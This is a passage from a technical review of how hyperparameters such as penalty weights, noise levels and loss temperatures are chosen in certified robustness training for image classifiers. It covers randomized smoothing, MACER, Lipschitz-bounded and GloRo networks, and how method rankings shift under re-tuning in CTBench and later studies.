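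The inference is better supported for transfer between radii, because results at the extremes of α bound the loss of accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, raising α from 0.01 to 1 lowers the natural accuracy of Mao and colleagues' networks by 11 points and their certified accuracy by 8. An α of 0.5 carried over from a larger radius would probably cause part of that loss. In the other direction, an α of 0.01 at 8/255 comes close to plain adversarial training, which leaves certified accuracy near zero.

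A direct test of whether the best α depends on the data set would train on TinyImageNet twice, once with the α tuned on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and once with the α tuned on TinyImageNet, and compare the accuracies. This comparison isn't possible for CC-IBP, because De Palma and colleagues chose α = 0.01 in both settings.

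## Penalty weights in randomized smoothing and Lipschitz-bounded networks

Much of the variation in α between benchmarks depends on what branch and bound can prove. Randomized smoothing and Lipschitz-bounded networks do not need that search. Randomized smoothing bases its guarantee on a vote over noisy copies of the image, and Lipschitz-bounded networks base theirs on a limit on how fast the outputs can change. The best settings for both still vary with the data and the radius.

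Both families usually measure a perturbation by its L2 length, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, rather than by the largest single change. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so changing each by 2/255 gives an L2 length of 0.43. Certifying an L2 radius of 0.25 is therefore a very different task from certifying against changes of up to ε = 0.25 in every value.

### Certifying by vote

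*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) turns any base network into a smoothed classifier:

1. Add random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the image, many times over, and let the base network classify each copy.
2. Answer with the class that gets the most votes.
3. Compute a cautious lower estimate p of that class's share of the vote. If p is above one half, no perturbation with an L2 length below σ × Φ⁻¹(p) changes the answer.

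Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations: 0 for 0.5, 1.28 for 0.9 and 2.33 for 0.99. At σ = 0.5, a share of 0.9 certifies a radius of 0.64. Researchers usually draw 100,000 noisy copies per image and accept a 0.1% chance that the estimate is too high. Even if every copy gets the same label, the estimate is only 0.99993, which caps the certified radius at about 3.8σ.

A tighter formula also uses the runner-up's share. If the top class gets 45% of the votes and the runner-up 10%, the simple formula certifies nothing, while the tighter one certifies a radius of 0.58σ. According to *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025), the tighter formula helps most at high noise levels, where votes are more spread out. The formula therefore matters much as the verifier does for MTL-IBP, because a better formula can change which σ looks best.

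The noise level σ is one of two settings that govern the trade-off, and unlike α, it remains part of the classifier after training. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, report these certified accuracies on CIFAR-10, in per cent, for networks trained on noisy images without any robustness penalty:

| σ | Radius 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
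|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 81.3 | 66.7 | 50.0 | 32.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 68.7 | 57.6 | 45.7 | 34.0 | 23.7 | 9.4 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 51.5 | 44.1 | 36.5 | 29.4 | 23.8 | 13.1 | 6.0 |

Accuracy at radius 0 is the smoothed classifier's natural accuracy. The lowest noise level gives the highest accuracy up to a radius of 0.5 but certifies nothing at 1.0, which is above its cap of 0.95. In *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020), the average certified radius rises with the noise level σ until σ reaches some point between 0.5 and 1.0, then falls because heavy noise obscures classes that occupy narrow regions of the input space.

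### MACER: a penalty on the missing radius

The other setting is a penalty weight in training. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2020), in *MACER*, penalise the certified radius directly. For each image they average the network's class probabilities over 16 noisy copies (two on ImageNet) and minimise

classification loss + (λσ/2) × max(γ − ξ, 0)

where ξ is Φ⁻¹ of the right class's average probability minus Φ⁻¹ of the runner-up's. The certified radius is σξ/2, so the penalty equals λ times the amount by which that radius falls short of a target, σγ/2. It applies only to images that the smoothed network already gets right. With γ = 8, the target is 4σ, slightly more than certification can ever report with 100,000 copies.

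These are the values of λ that Zhai and colleagues used, with λσ/2 in brackets:

| Data set | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 12 (1.5) | 4 (1) | 0, then 12 (6) |
| ImageNet | 6 (0.75) | 3 (0.75) | 3 (1.5) |
| SVHN | 12 (1.5) | 12 (3) | |
| MNIST | 16 (2) | 16 (4) | 16 (8) |

Part of the variation in λ comes from the choice of units. On ImageNet, λ halves when σ doubles from 0.25 to 0.5, which leaves the multiplier on the shortfall in ξ unchanged. For the same change in σ on CIFAR-10, λ falls by a factor of three, but the multiplier falls only by a third. The rest of the table doesn't follow this rule. For CIFAR-10 at σ = 1.0, Zhai and colleagues switched on the penalty only after the learning rate dropped. Jeong and Shin (2020), in *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers*, had to cut λ from 16 to 6 for training to succeed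 when they tried to reproduce the MNIST network at σ = 1.0.

Zhai and colleagues published a sweep of λ for CIFAR-10. At σ = 0.5, raising λ from 0 to 4 lowers natural accuracy from 69% to 66% and raises certified accuracy at radius 1.75 from 2% to 12%. Raising λ further to 16 lowers natural accuracy by another six points and raises certified accuracy at that radius by only two, so the trade-off worsens quickly, as it did for TRADES.

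### Consistency regularisation

Jeong and Shin use a simpler penalty, which asks the network to give similar answers on all noisy copies of an image. With F(x + δ) for the class probabilities on a noisy copy and F̂(x) for their average over the noise, they minimise the average of

cross-entropy(F(x + δ), y) + λ × cross-entropy(F(x + δ), F̂(x))

The penalty doesn't contain the label y. Jeong and Shin add it either to plain training on noisy images or to SmoothAdv, a 2019 method from Salman and colleagues that trains the smoothed classifier on attacked images. They chose these values of λ:

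| Data set | Added to | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | noisy images | 20 | 10 and 20 | 10 and 20 |
| CIFAR-10 | SmoothAdv | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| ImageNet | noisy images | | 10 | 10 |
| MNIST | noisy images | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| MNIST | SmoothAdv | 5 | 5 | 5 |

These weights vary less between data sets than MACER's do, but they drop by a factor of four or more when the base method already encourages robustness. The same weight can also have very different effects in similar objectives. Stability training, an older method, adds a penalty on differences between the clean and noisy predictions to the ordinary loss on the clean image. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25, consistency regularisation with λ = 20 reaches 75.9% natural accuracy, while stability training with any λ of 5 or more reaches only 10.7%, about chance level.

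Consistency regularisation collapses as well if λ is high enough. Jeong and Shin's sweep on MNIST at σ = 1.0 shows the whole range, with accuracies in per cent:

| λ | Radius 0 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | Average certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.4 | 79.9 | 59.6 | 32.6 | 10.8 | 1.620 |
| 1 | 96.0 | 81.0 | 63.1 | 38.7 | 15.5 | 1.707 |
| 5 | 95.0 | 79.5 | 63.3 | 41.8 | 20.6 | 1.741 |
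| 10 | 94.2 | 78.7 | 62.9 | 42.7 | 22.7 | 1.743 |
| 20 | 92.5 | 76.3 | 61.4 | 44.2 | 26.8 | 1.750 |
| 30 | 87.4 | 71.4 | 59.1 | 45.6 | 29.9 | 1.713 |
| 35 | 81.6 | 66.7 | 56.6 | 45.3 | 31.4 | 1.654 |
| 40 | 11.3 | 11.3 | 11.3 | 11.3 | 11.3 | 0.432 |

At λ = 40, the network predicts the same class for every image, with the largest certificate available. This can happen because the penalty doesn't use labels, just as TRADES leads to a constant classifier in the stripes example.

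### What the average certified radius rewards

The last column averages the certified radius over all test images, counting a misclassified image as zero. Many papers on smoothing use this score to rank methods, and it equals the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius. Zhai and colleagues adopted it because a smoothed classifier has a different certified accuracy at every radius, so two classifiers are hard to compare unless one is better at all of them.

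Choosing λ by that average builds in a preference about which radii matter. In the MNIST sweep, the average is highest at λ = 20, but a user who cares about radius 1.0 would choose λ = 1, and one who cares about radius 2.5 would choose λ = 35. The average also barely distinguishes between quite different networks. From λ = 5 to λ = 20 it rises by 0.009, or 0.5%, while natural accuracy falls by 2.5 points and accuracy at radius 2.5 rises by 6.2 points.

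Sun and colleagues argue that researchers should stop using the score altogether. They first prove that a classifier which always gives the same answer can reach any average, however high, if the certification draws enough noisy copies. Their example has two equally common classes and σ = 1. One classifier always answers with the same class, and the other gives the right answer on 90% of the noisy copies of every image:

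| Noisy copies per image | Constant classifier | 90% classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The ranking flips twice as the number of copies grows. With 100,000 copies, the constant classifier scores about 1.9, while the other classifier can never exceed 1.28.

This example matters less when there are more classes. Jeong and Shin's collapsed network is a constant classifier of this kind, and it scored 0.432, compared with 1.750 for the best λ. To match the higher score on ten digits, it would need more than 10⁵⁰ noisy copies of each image.

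The more damaging argument is that a method can raise its average score by increasing the vote share on images the network already classifies correctly and neglecting the rest. Φ⁻¹ is very steep near 1, so raising an image's vote share from 0.99 to 0.999 adds as much to the score as raising another image's share from 0 to 0.76. An image whose share stays below one half adds nothing.

Sun and colleagues find this pattern in the published methods. They measured the ratio of the average training gradient size on easy images, those with a vote share above one half, to that on hard images. It was 0.45 for plain training on noisy images and 4.28 for CAT-RS, the earlier method with the highest average certified radius. They then modified plain training to neglect hard images deliberately, by dropping them after a warm-up, sampling the easiest images more often, and searching for noise that still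 fools the network. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 1.0, this gave an average certified radius of 0.844, against 0.815 for CAT-RS. Natural accuracy fell from 51.5% with plain training to 42.0%, while certified accuracy at radius 2.5 rose from 2.3% to 16.1%.

So the score does measure robustness at large radii, and Sun and colleagues accept that the field has made progress there. They recommend reporting the best certified accuracy at each radius over all values of σ, or the full distribution of vote shares when the number of noisy copies varies. With either, a reader could see which setting suits a particular radius.

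### Whether smoothing papers compare methods fairly

Mao and colleagues benchmark only deterministic methods. They suggest that unfair comparisons "may also be prevalent" in smoothing, since papers differ in networks, training procedures, settings and noise, but they don't test this.

Zhai and colleagues reported that MACER had a higher average certified radius than even the best of several hundred SmoothAdv networks at every noise level on CIFAR-10. Jeong and Shin then recertified the published networks on all 10,000 test images. They traced a discrepancy in MACER's scores to Zhai and colleagues' code, which by default certifies only 500 consecutive images.

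| σ | Zhai and colleagues: MACER | Zhai and colleagues: SmoothAdv | Jeong and Shin: MACER | Jeong and Shin: SmoothAdv, fixed settings | Jeong and Shin: SmoothAdv, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.556 | 0.538 | 0.531 | | 0.544 |
| 0.5 | 0.726 | 0.709 | 0.691 | 0.689 | 0.717 |
| 1.0 | 0.792 | 0.787 | 0.744 | 0.682 | 0.785 |

On the full test set, tuned SmoothAdv outperforms MACER at all three noise levels. With one fixed group of settings, it ties with MACER at σ = 0.5 and does clearly worse at σ = 1.0. A paper could therefore support either ranking at σ = 1.0, depending on whether SmoothAdv was tuned.

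The tuned settings, which Salman and colleagues had searched for on the 110-layer ResNet-110, didn't carry over to other networks. On the much smaller ResNet-20 at σ = 0.5, the tuned settings gave an average of 0.682, against 0.692 for the fixed settings. They lowered natural accuracy by 12 points and raised certified accuracy at radius 1.75 by eight points, so they mostly traded one for the other.

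Baselines have also changed over time. For plain training on noisy CIFAR-10 images at σ = 0.25, Jeong and Shin report a score of 0.424. Sun and colleagues, who use four noisy copies of each training image, report 0.486, which closes about half of the gap to consistency regularisation (0.551). At σ = 1.0, however, the newer baseline is no better than the older one.

It is harder to establish how common such problems are. Sun and colleagues surveyed 13 papers from major conferences and found that seven claimed the best results based on the average certified radius, without higher certified accuracy at every radius. This shows that the use of a questionable score was widespread, but not that baselines were badly tuned. Sun and colleagues themselves took the older methods' networks or settings from the original papers. The conjecture is plausible and correct in at least one prominent case, but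 testing it properly would require retuning every method with the same budget.

### Certificates from a limit on slope

A function is L-Lipschitz if moving its input by a distance d changes its output by at most L × d. Suppose a two-class network has a single score, positive for one class and negative for the other, and is 1-Lipschitz. If the score is 0.3, no perturbation shorter than 0.3 can bring it to zero, so the score is also the certified radius. With more classes, if each score is 1-Lipschitz, the certified radius is half the gap between the top two scores.

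Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021), in *Pay attention to your loss*, build networks from layers that can't stretch distances, so the whole network is 1-Lipschitz whatever weights it learns. They point out that this limit alone doesn't reduce accuracy, because dividing an ordinary network's scores by its Lipschitz constant makes it 1-Lipschitz without changing its decisions. Accuracy suffers because the usual loss is scaled for larger scores than such a network can produce.

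A temperature t in the loss corrects for this:

log(1 + e^(−t × margin))

Suppose one image is classified correctly with a margin of 0.5 and another is misclassified with a margin of −0.1. At t = 1, the misclassified image's gradient is only 1.4 times as large as the other's, so much of the training signal goes towards widening a margin that is already positive. At t = 8, it is 38 times as large, and training concentrates on the error. A high temperature therefore favours accuracy and a low one favours large certificates, so raising t, like raising κ, has the opposite effect to raising a penalty weight.

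Béthune and colleagues, who write τ for this temperature, trained the same small network on CIFAR-10 at six values. The results in per cent, with L2 radii:

| t | Natural | Certified, 36/255 | Certified, 72/255 | Certified, 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 62.79 | 30.75 | 9.96 | 2.04 |
| 4 | 62.07 | 42.89 | 25.53 | 13.08 |
| 2 | 56.83 | 44.56 | 32.98 | 23.13 |
| 1 | 50.97 | 43.31 | 36.15 | 29.26 |
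| 0.5 | 44.97 | 39.80 | 34.78 | 30.35 |
| 0.25 | 40.64 | 37.03 | 33.46 | 29.74 |

The best t for natural accuracy is 8, and it falls to 2, 1 and then 0.5 as the radius grows. Most software implicitly sets t = 1, and Béthune and colleagues blame this default for part of the poor reputation of 1-Lipschitz networks. One of their small networks reached 88.2% validation accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a well-chosen loss setting.

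They also repeated the experiment on fractions of the training set. This separates the effect of the amount of data from that of the kind of image, which comparing CIFAR-10 with TinyImageNet could not. At radius 36/255, the best temperature t is 2 with all or half of the images, 1 with a quarter or a tenth, 0.5 with a twentieth and 1 again with a fiftieth. Results for neighbouring values of t often differ by less than a point, so the individual optima are uncertain, but scarce data seem to favour a lower temperature.

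Training at temperature t is equivalent to training a network whose Lipschitz constant is t. *LiST* (2026) uses this link to improve calibration, the match between a network's confidence and its accuracy. Rescaling the scores after training is not equivalent, because it leaves the decisions and certificates unchanged. In object detection, *LipSSD* (2026) applies the temperature to the classification loss but not the localization loss. It also divides the classification loss by t, so that a higher temperature doesn't inflate its gradient relative to that of the localization loss.

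A margin setting can have the same effect as a temperature. The hinge loss, max(0, m − margin), is zero once an image's margin reaches m, so a larger m encourages larger certificates. The HKR loss multiplies the hinge loss by a weight and subtracts the margin, which rewards ever larger margins. At weight zero, only the margin term remains, and Béthune and colleagues prove that the resulting classifier can be wrong on almost half of all inputs even when the classes don't overlap.

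The choice between these losses can matter as much as their settings. Béthune and colleagues gave the CIFAR-100 images random labels and trained a network to memorise them. Cross-entropy with t = 256 and HKR with a weight of 256 both fitted at least 99.8% of the images. Robust accuracy at radius 36/255 was 38% with cross-entropy and 91% with HKR, whose margin they had set to that radius. The experiment measures memorisation, so the gap on new images could be much smaller.

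### GloRo networks

Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, leave the layers free and make a small Lipschitz bound part of the training goal. They multiply together a bound for each layer to get a limit K on how fast each class score can change. The network then receives an extra class, "not robust", whose score is the highest that any rival class could reach relative to the winner:

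largest rival score + (K of the rival + K of the winner) × ε

Suppose the top two scores are 5 and 3 and both limits are 2. At an L2 radius of 0.3, the extra class scores 3 + (2 + 2) × 0.3 = 4.2, which is below 5, so the answer is certified. At a radius of 0.6, it scores 5.4, which is above 5, so the answer is not certified.

A GloRo network can learn from the ordinary loss alone, since its extra class, "not robust", is never the right label. Leino and colleagues got higher certified accuracy with a loss modelled on TRADES, which adds λ times the difference between the class probabilities with and without the extra class. This penalty is computed from an upper bound, while the TRADES penalty is computed from an attack. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 36/255, the GloRo network has 77.0% natural and 58.4% certified accuracy, compared with 85.7% and 0% for an ordinarily trained network.

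Leino and colleagues found settings for BCP, one of the methods they compared against, that worked better on MNIST than the published ones. They used the better settings, but took other results from the original papers where they could.

### Cheaper certificates, easier curves

Leino and colleagues also timed certification of the CIFAR-10 test set. It took 0.4 seconds with their own network and 36,845 seconds, a little over ten hours, with randomized smoothing. Smoothing is slow, but its running time is known in advance, whereas branch and bound with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image could in principle take almost four months.

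In both families, certification computes a radius for each image, so one run yields certified accuracy at every radius, whereas a deterministic verifier that answers yes or no for a given ε needs a new run for each ε. Training a network for every weight still takes a long time. Zhai and colleagues needed 62 hours to train one MACER network for CIFAR-10 on a single graphics processor, so a sweep over six values of λ would take about 15 days.

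Certificates for Béthune and colleagues' six networks take almost no computation, so the networks are easy to compare at more than one radius. At 36/255, only the networks with t = 8, 4 and 2 are on the trade-off curve, because the one with t = 2 has higher natural and certified accuracy than the remaining three. At 108/255, every network except the one with t = 0.25 is on the curve. Tuning t for certified accuracy at 108/255 would select 0.5, but at 36/255 that network's natural accuracy is 12 points lower than that of the network with t = 2, and its certified accuracy is 5 points lower.

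## How weights are chosen in practice, and how rankings change when they are re-tuned

A Lipschitz bound can certify a whole test set in under a second, so comparing several settings takes little time once the networks are trained. Certifying a single network trained with an IBP-based method can take days, and papers usually report one setting per method. The setting they report depends on how the researchers searched and what they were trying to maximise.

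### Hand tuning and quoted baselines

De Palma and colleagues tuned MTL-IBP's α and L1 coefficient by hand. They took most other settings from earlier work, and on TinyImageNet they reused their training schedule for CIFAR-10 at 2/255. They judged settings by accuracy on the evaluation images, as most earlier researchers in the area seem to have done.

They did not retrain most of the methods they compared against. Their CIFAR-10 comparison at 2/255 contains three networks of their own and eight results quoted from other papers. Mao and colleagues explain that researchers often quote results because rerunning old methods takes a lot of computation, but the quoted results come from different verifiers with different time limits.

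MTL-IBP's lead over plain IBP also depends on which IBP result is quoted. De Palma and colleagues use a certified accuracy of 56.18%, which comes from a network twice as wide as theirs and puts MTL-IBP 7.1 points ahead. If they had used the 52.85% that Shi and colleagues reported for CNN7, the lead would have been 10.4 points. To their credit, they chose the result that gives their own method the smaller lead. Still, a reader can't tell how much of the 7.1 points comes from the loss and how much from the effort each group put into tuning.

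Quoted results can also be hard to trace. De Palma and colleagues, Mao and colleagues, and Kaulen and colleagues all list the same CROWN-IBP result for TinyImageNet (25.62% natural and 17.93% certified accuracy), but each group credits it to a different paper.

### The best of three runs

A number called the seed determines the random choices in training, such as the starting parameters and the order of the images. According to Mao and colleagues, earlier papers ran each experiment with three seeds and reported only the best result. If results follow a normal distribution, the best of three is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Mao and colleagues measured standard deviations in certified accuracy of 0.18 to 0.62 points, depending on the method. Reporting the best run would therefore add about 0.15 points for the most stable methods and 0.5 for the least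 stable one.

When De Palma and colleagues repeated their CC-IBP experiment at 8/255, certified accuracy ranged from 34.73% to 35.34%, with a mean of 35.06%. They reported 35.27% in their main comparison, which is above the mean but below the highest result, so published numbers are not always best runs.

Mao and colleagues use the same fixed seed for every experiment, so they can't pick the best of three runs. But tuning on one seed can still favour settings that happen to do well with that seed, and their repeated runs suggest that this happened. In 23 of 30 combinations of method and task, the certified accuracy in their main results is higher than the average over three seeds. Without selection, we would expect about 15. The excess is mostly small, at most 0.67 points, for IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255.

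### What counts as the best setting

Kaulen and colleagues looked at how earlier researchers decided which setting was best. They found that Mao and colleagues maximised certified accuracy, De Palma and colleagues used a sum of natural and certified accuracy, and most others did not disclose a criterion.

The criterion can decide the winner. These are the MTL-IBP results on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, in per cent:

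| Tuned by | Natural | Certified | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Palma and colleagues | 80.11 | 63.24 | 143.35 |
| Mao and colleagues | 78.82 | 64.41 | 143.23 |

De Palma and colleagues' network has 1.29 points more natural accuracy and 1.17 points less certified accuracy than Mao and colleagues' network, so its sum of the two is 0.12 points higher. The networks are equally good for someone who values a point of certified accuracy at about 1.10 points of natural accuracy, and Mao and colleagues' network is better for anyone who values it more. If we take certified accuracy as the accuracy under attack, the networks have equal expected accuracy when attackers supply about 52% of the inputs. Which group tuned better depends on how much someone values certified accuracy, so more careful measurement wouldn't settle it.

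The search spaces differed as well, because Mao and colleagues did not try any α as small as De Palma and colleagues' 0.004.

Even a single paper may not use a consistent criterion to choose the weight. At 8/255, De Palma and colleagues report MTL-IBP with α = 0.5 in their main comparison, with 53.35% natural and 35.44% certified accuracy. In a separate validation study, they trained it with α = 0.3 and got 57.15% and 33.84%, so the sum of the two accuracies was 2.2 points higher. Either they didn't try 0.3 when tuning for the main comparison, or they gave certified accuracy more weight there. The criterion can also reverse the ranking of two methods. In the same validation study, SABR with τ = 0.4 beats CC-IBP with α = 0.5 by 2.0 points on the sum but loses to it by 1.6 points on certified accuracy.

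### How CTBench compares the methods

Mao and colleagues blame "systematically under-tuned hyperparameters" for much of the difficulty in comparing methods, and they built the CTBench benchmark to fix this. It implements six certified training methods in shared code: IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR, MTL-IBP, TAPS and STAPS. TAPS, from 2023, splits the network in two, bounds the first part with IBP and runs an attack on the second. STAPS combines TAPS with SABR's small box.

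Mao and colleagues train CNN7 with every method, using the same initialisation and number of training passes on each task. To certify an image, they try IBP and CROWN-IBP first and run MN-BaB only if both fail, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. They also corrected how earlier code handled batch normalisation. One correction made it possible to mix in the natural loss, as described earlier. Another changed how batches too large for the processor's memory are normalised. Earlier code split them into parts and used each part's own average and spread, whereas CTBench uses those of the whole batch.

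Mao and colleagues chose settings by grid search, trying combinations from fixed lists. The lists contain six or seven L1 coefficients, four values of w from 0.7 to 1 and, for MTL-IBP, three values of α per task. Kaulen and colleagues estimated that this takes up to 250 evaluations. Mao and colleagues narrowed the lists where they thought experience justified it and kept some published values.

These are the certified accuracies in per cent, with the originally reported result before the arrow and the CTBench result after it:

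| Method | MNIST, 0.1 | MNIST, 0.3 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 97.95 → 98.26 | 93.10 → 93.80 | 52.85 → 55.99 | 34.97 → 35.28 | 17.87 → 19.82 |
| CROWN-IBP | 97.76 → 98.21 | 92.98 → 93.90 | 53.97 → 57.11 | 33.38 → 32.59 | 17.93 → 22.14 |
| SABR | 98.22 → 98.40 | 93.40 → 93.68 | 62.84 → 63.61 | 35.13 → 35.34 | 20.46 → 20.96 |
| TAPS | 98.39 → 98.52 | 93.62 → 93.95 | 61.56 → 61.27 | 35.10 → 35.25 | 20.82 → 21.58 |
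| STAPS | 98.37 → 98.47 | 93.51 → 93.64 | 62.98 → 64.21 | 34.65 → 35.11 | 22.16 → 22.31 |
| MTL-IBP | 98.38 → 98.37 | 93.62 → 93.90 | 63.24 → 64.41 | 35.44 → 35.41 | 26.09 → 27.73 |

Certified accuracy rises in 26 of the 30 cases, and the two oldest methods, IBP and CROWN-IBP, usually gain the most. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255 they gain 3.1 points each, while no newer method gains more than about 1.2. MTL-IBP, the best newer method at this radius, still leads IBP by 8.4 points, down from 10.4. On TinyImageNet, its lead shrinks from 8.2 to 7.9 points.

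On MNIST at 0.3, the newer methods' lead over IBP nearly vanishes. Mao and colleagues compare certified errors (100% minus certified accuracy). In the original reports, IBP's error was 6.90% and the best newer methods' was 6.38%, a relative difference of 8.15%. In CTBench, the errors are 6.20% and 6.05%, a relative difference of 2.48%. On a test set of 10,000 images, the lead falls from 52 images to 15. The remaining difference could be due to chance, because the average certified accuracies over three seeds are 93.82% for IBP and 93.90% for TAPS, with standard deviations of about 0.1. The ranking of the other methods changes too. IBP overtakes SABR, and CROWN-IBP moves from last place to joint second.

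Seeds matter even more on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The table gives Mao and colleagues' results for their main run and for three seeds, in per cent:

| Method | Certified: main run | Certified: average | Certified: standard deviation | Natural: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 35.28 | 34.99 | 0.28 | 48.74 |
| CROWN-IBP | 32.59 | 32.49 | 0.18 | 48.24 |
| SABR | 35.34 | 34.97 | 0.62 | 52.51 |
| TAPS | 35.25 | 34.89 | 0.40 | 49.82 |
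| STAPS | 35.11 | 35.32 | 0.25 | 51.46 |
| MTL-IBP | 35.41 | 35.23 | 0.18 | 53.72 |

All the averages except CROWN-IBP's are within 0.43 points of each other. STAPS rises from fifth in the main run to first on average, while SABR drops from second to fourth. The ranking of these five methods by certified accuracy therefore mostly reflects differences between random seeds.

MTL-IBP and IBP differ much more clearly in natural accuracy, where MTL-IBP averages five points higher and the standard deviation between runs is below half a point for both. So MTL-IBP improves on IBP at this radius, but not in the accuracy that Mao and colleagues were maximising.

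### Separating tuning from code

It would be useful to know how much of the improvement in CTBench comes from tuning and how much from the corrected code. Measuring this takes four results, for the old and new code with the old and new settings. For IBP on MNIST at 0.3, Mao and colleagues give three of the four:

- old code, old settings: 93.10%
- new code, old settings: 93.18%
- new code, new settings: 93.80%

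Here the new code adds 0.08 points and the new settings add 0.62. Part of the 0.62 comes from L1 regularisation, since Mao and colleagues' IBP network reaches only 93.56% certified accuracy without it. The training radius may account for some of the rest. According to De Palma and colleagues, Shi and colleagues trained at 0.4 for this task, and CTBench trains at 0.3.

Mao and colleagues warn that even this example doesn't separate the two effects faithfully. One reason is that w can be tuned only in the corrected code. The old code required w = 1, so the fourth result, from the old code with w = 0.7, doesn't exist. Another reason is that the published results are the best of three runs, which makes them hard to reproduce even with the original code and settings.

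Their conclusion that attempts at a full separation "are doomed to fail" seems too strong for most of their results. Their chosen settings have w below 1 in only 7 of the 30 cases. In the other 23, someone could get the missing result by running the new settings in the old code with several seeds. This would take a lot of compute, and the two effects might still interact, but it would at least show how large the interaction is.

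There is some evidence that the effect of the code can be very large. Mao and colleagues also ran the CNN5 test described earlier in De Palma and colleagues' code. The certified accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Method | CTBench | De Palma and colleagues' code |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 92.88 | 81.81 |
| SABR | 92.62 | 90.87 |
| MTL-IBP | 92.49 | 91.45 |

MTL-IBP leads IBP by 9.6 points in one code base but trails it by 0.4 points in the other. However, Mao and colleagues label the rows by code and settings together, so the settings may also differ. IBP's 81.81% is also so low that the run may have failed.

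### SABR against CROWN-IBP on TinyImageNet

The comparison between SABR and CROWN-IBP on TinyImageNet has now come out three different ways. Results are in per cent, and the lead is in points:

| Reported in | SABR: natural | SABR: certified | CROWN-IBP: natural | CROWN-IBP: certified | SABR's certified lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reports | 28.85 | 20.46 | 25.62 | 17.93 | 2.53 |
| CTBench (2025) | 30.58 | 20.96 | 28.44 | 22.14 | −1.18 |
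| Kaulen and colleagues (2026) | 40.61 | 28.86 | 30.82 | 22.20 | 6.66 |

The order reversed twice, but the evidence for CROWN-IBP's lead in CTBench is weak. Over three seeds, Mao and colleagues averaged 21.69% for CROWN-IBP and 21.14% for SABR. The 0.55-point gap is only about twice its standard error, which is estimated from very few runs. SABR also had higher natural accuracy, so it would still have ranked above CROWN-IBP on the sum of the two accuracies.

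SABR's lead in the 2026 results is much better supported. Kaulen and colleagues treat differences of up to 0.5 points as noise, and SABR is ahead by 6.7 points of certified accuracy and 9.8 points of natural accuracy. CROWN-IBP's certified accuracy hardly changed after CTBench, so nearly all of the change in the gap between the two methods comes from SABR.

CTBench missed the better SABR settings because of how its search treated the box ratio τ. Mao and colleagues raised τ above its published value only if accuracy under attack was far above certified accuracy. On TinyImageNet the gap was only 0.20 percentage points (21.16% versus 20.96%), so they left τ at the published 0.4.

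But a gap that small is a reason to try lowering τ. The verifier was already certifying almost every image that withstood attack, so making the network easier to verify could add at most 0.2 points. Any further gain had to come from the network withstanding attack on more images, which a smaller box leaves it freer to do. The search did not include lower values of τ. Kaulen and colleagues let τ range from 0.001 to 0.5, and their SABR network with the highest certified accuracy uses 0.002.

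Before CTBench appeared, De Palma and colleagues had re-tuned SABR on TinyImageNet with τ = 0.01 and reached 38.68% natural and 25.85% certified accuracy. They blamed the lower published results on insufficient tuning and inadequate regularisation. CTBench compares its own SABR network with the original certified accuracy of 20.46% rather than with this re-tuned result, so the network counts as an improvement on the literature even though its certified accuracy is 4.9 points below that of De Palma and colleagues.

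It would be wrong to credit the whole gain to τ, because many other things changed as well:

| SABR on TinyImageNet | De Palma and colleagues | CTBench | Kaulen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ | 0.01 | 0.4 | 0.002 |
| L1 coefficient, in millionths | 50 | 10 | 9.3 |
| Scaling of training radius | 1 | 1 | 1.777 |
| Scaling of attack radius | 1 | 1 | 2.721 |
| Attack steps | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Training passes while the radius grows | 80 | 80 | 44 |
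| Optimiser | Adam | Adam | RAdam |
| Weight of warm-up regulariser | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.824 |
| Batch size | 128 | 128 | 512 |
| Verifier | OVAL | MN-BaB | α,β-CROWN |
| Time limit per image, in seconds | 1,800 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Natural accuracy, % | 38.68 | 30.58 | 40.61 |
| Certified accuracy, % | 25.85 | 20.96 | 28.86 |

We can rule out the verifier as an important cause. Only 21.16% of images withstood attack on the CTBench network, so no verifier could have certified more than that. The batch size probably didn't help either, since Kaulen and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that larger batches hurt certified training.

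De Palma and colleagues' result allows a rough split of the rest. Their settings resemble CTBench's except for τ and the L1 coefficient, and their certified accuracy is 4.9 points higher, about 60% of the total gain of 7.9 points. Most of the 4.9 points probably come from τ, because L1 regularisation changed certified accuracy by less than a point in Mao and colleagues' IBP experiments on TinyImageNet. But L1 regularisation may matter more at a small τ, where the verified loss restricts the network less, and the code also differed. The other 3.0 points came with a further reduction in τ and all the changes to the radii, schedule, optimiser and attack.

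Kaulen and colleagues' own code could also have contributed. They retrained models in it with published settings and got results similar to those in the original papers, but they checked only CIFAR-10. The cleanest test of τ would be to repeat the CTBench run with τ = 0.002 and everything else unchanged, but none of the three groups reports doing this.

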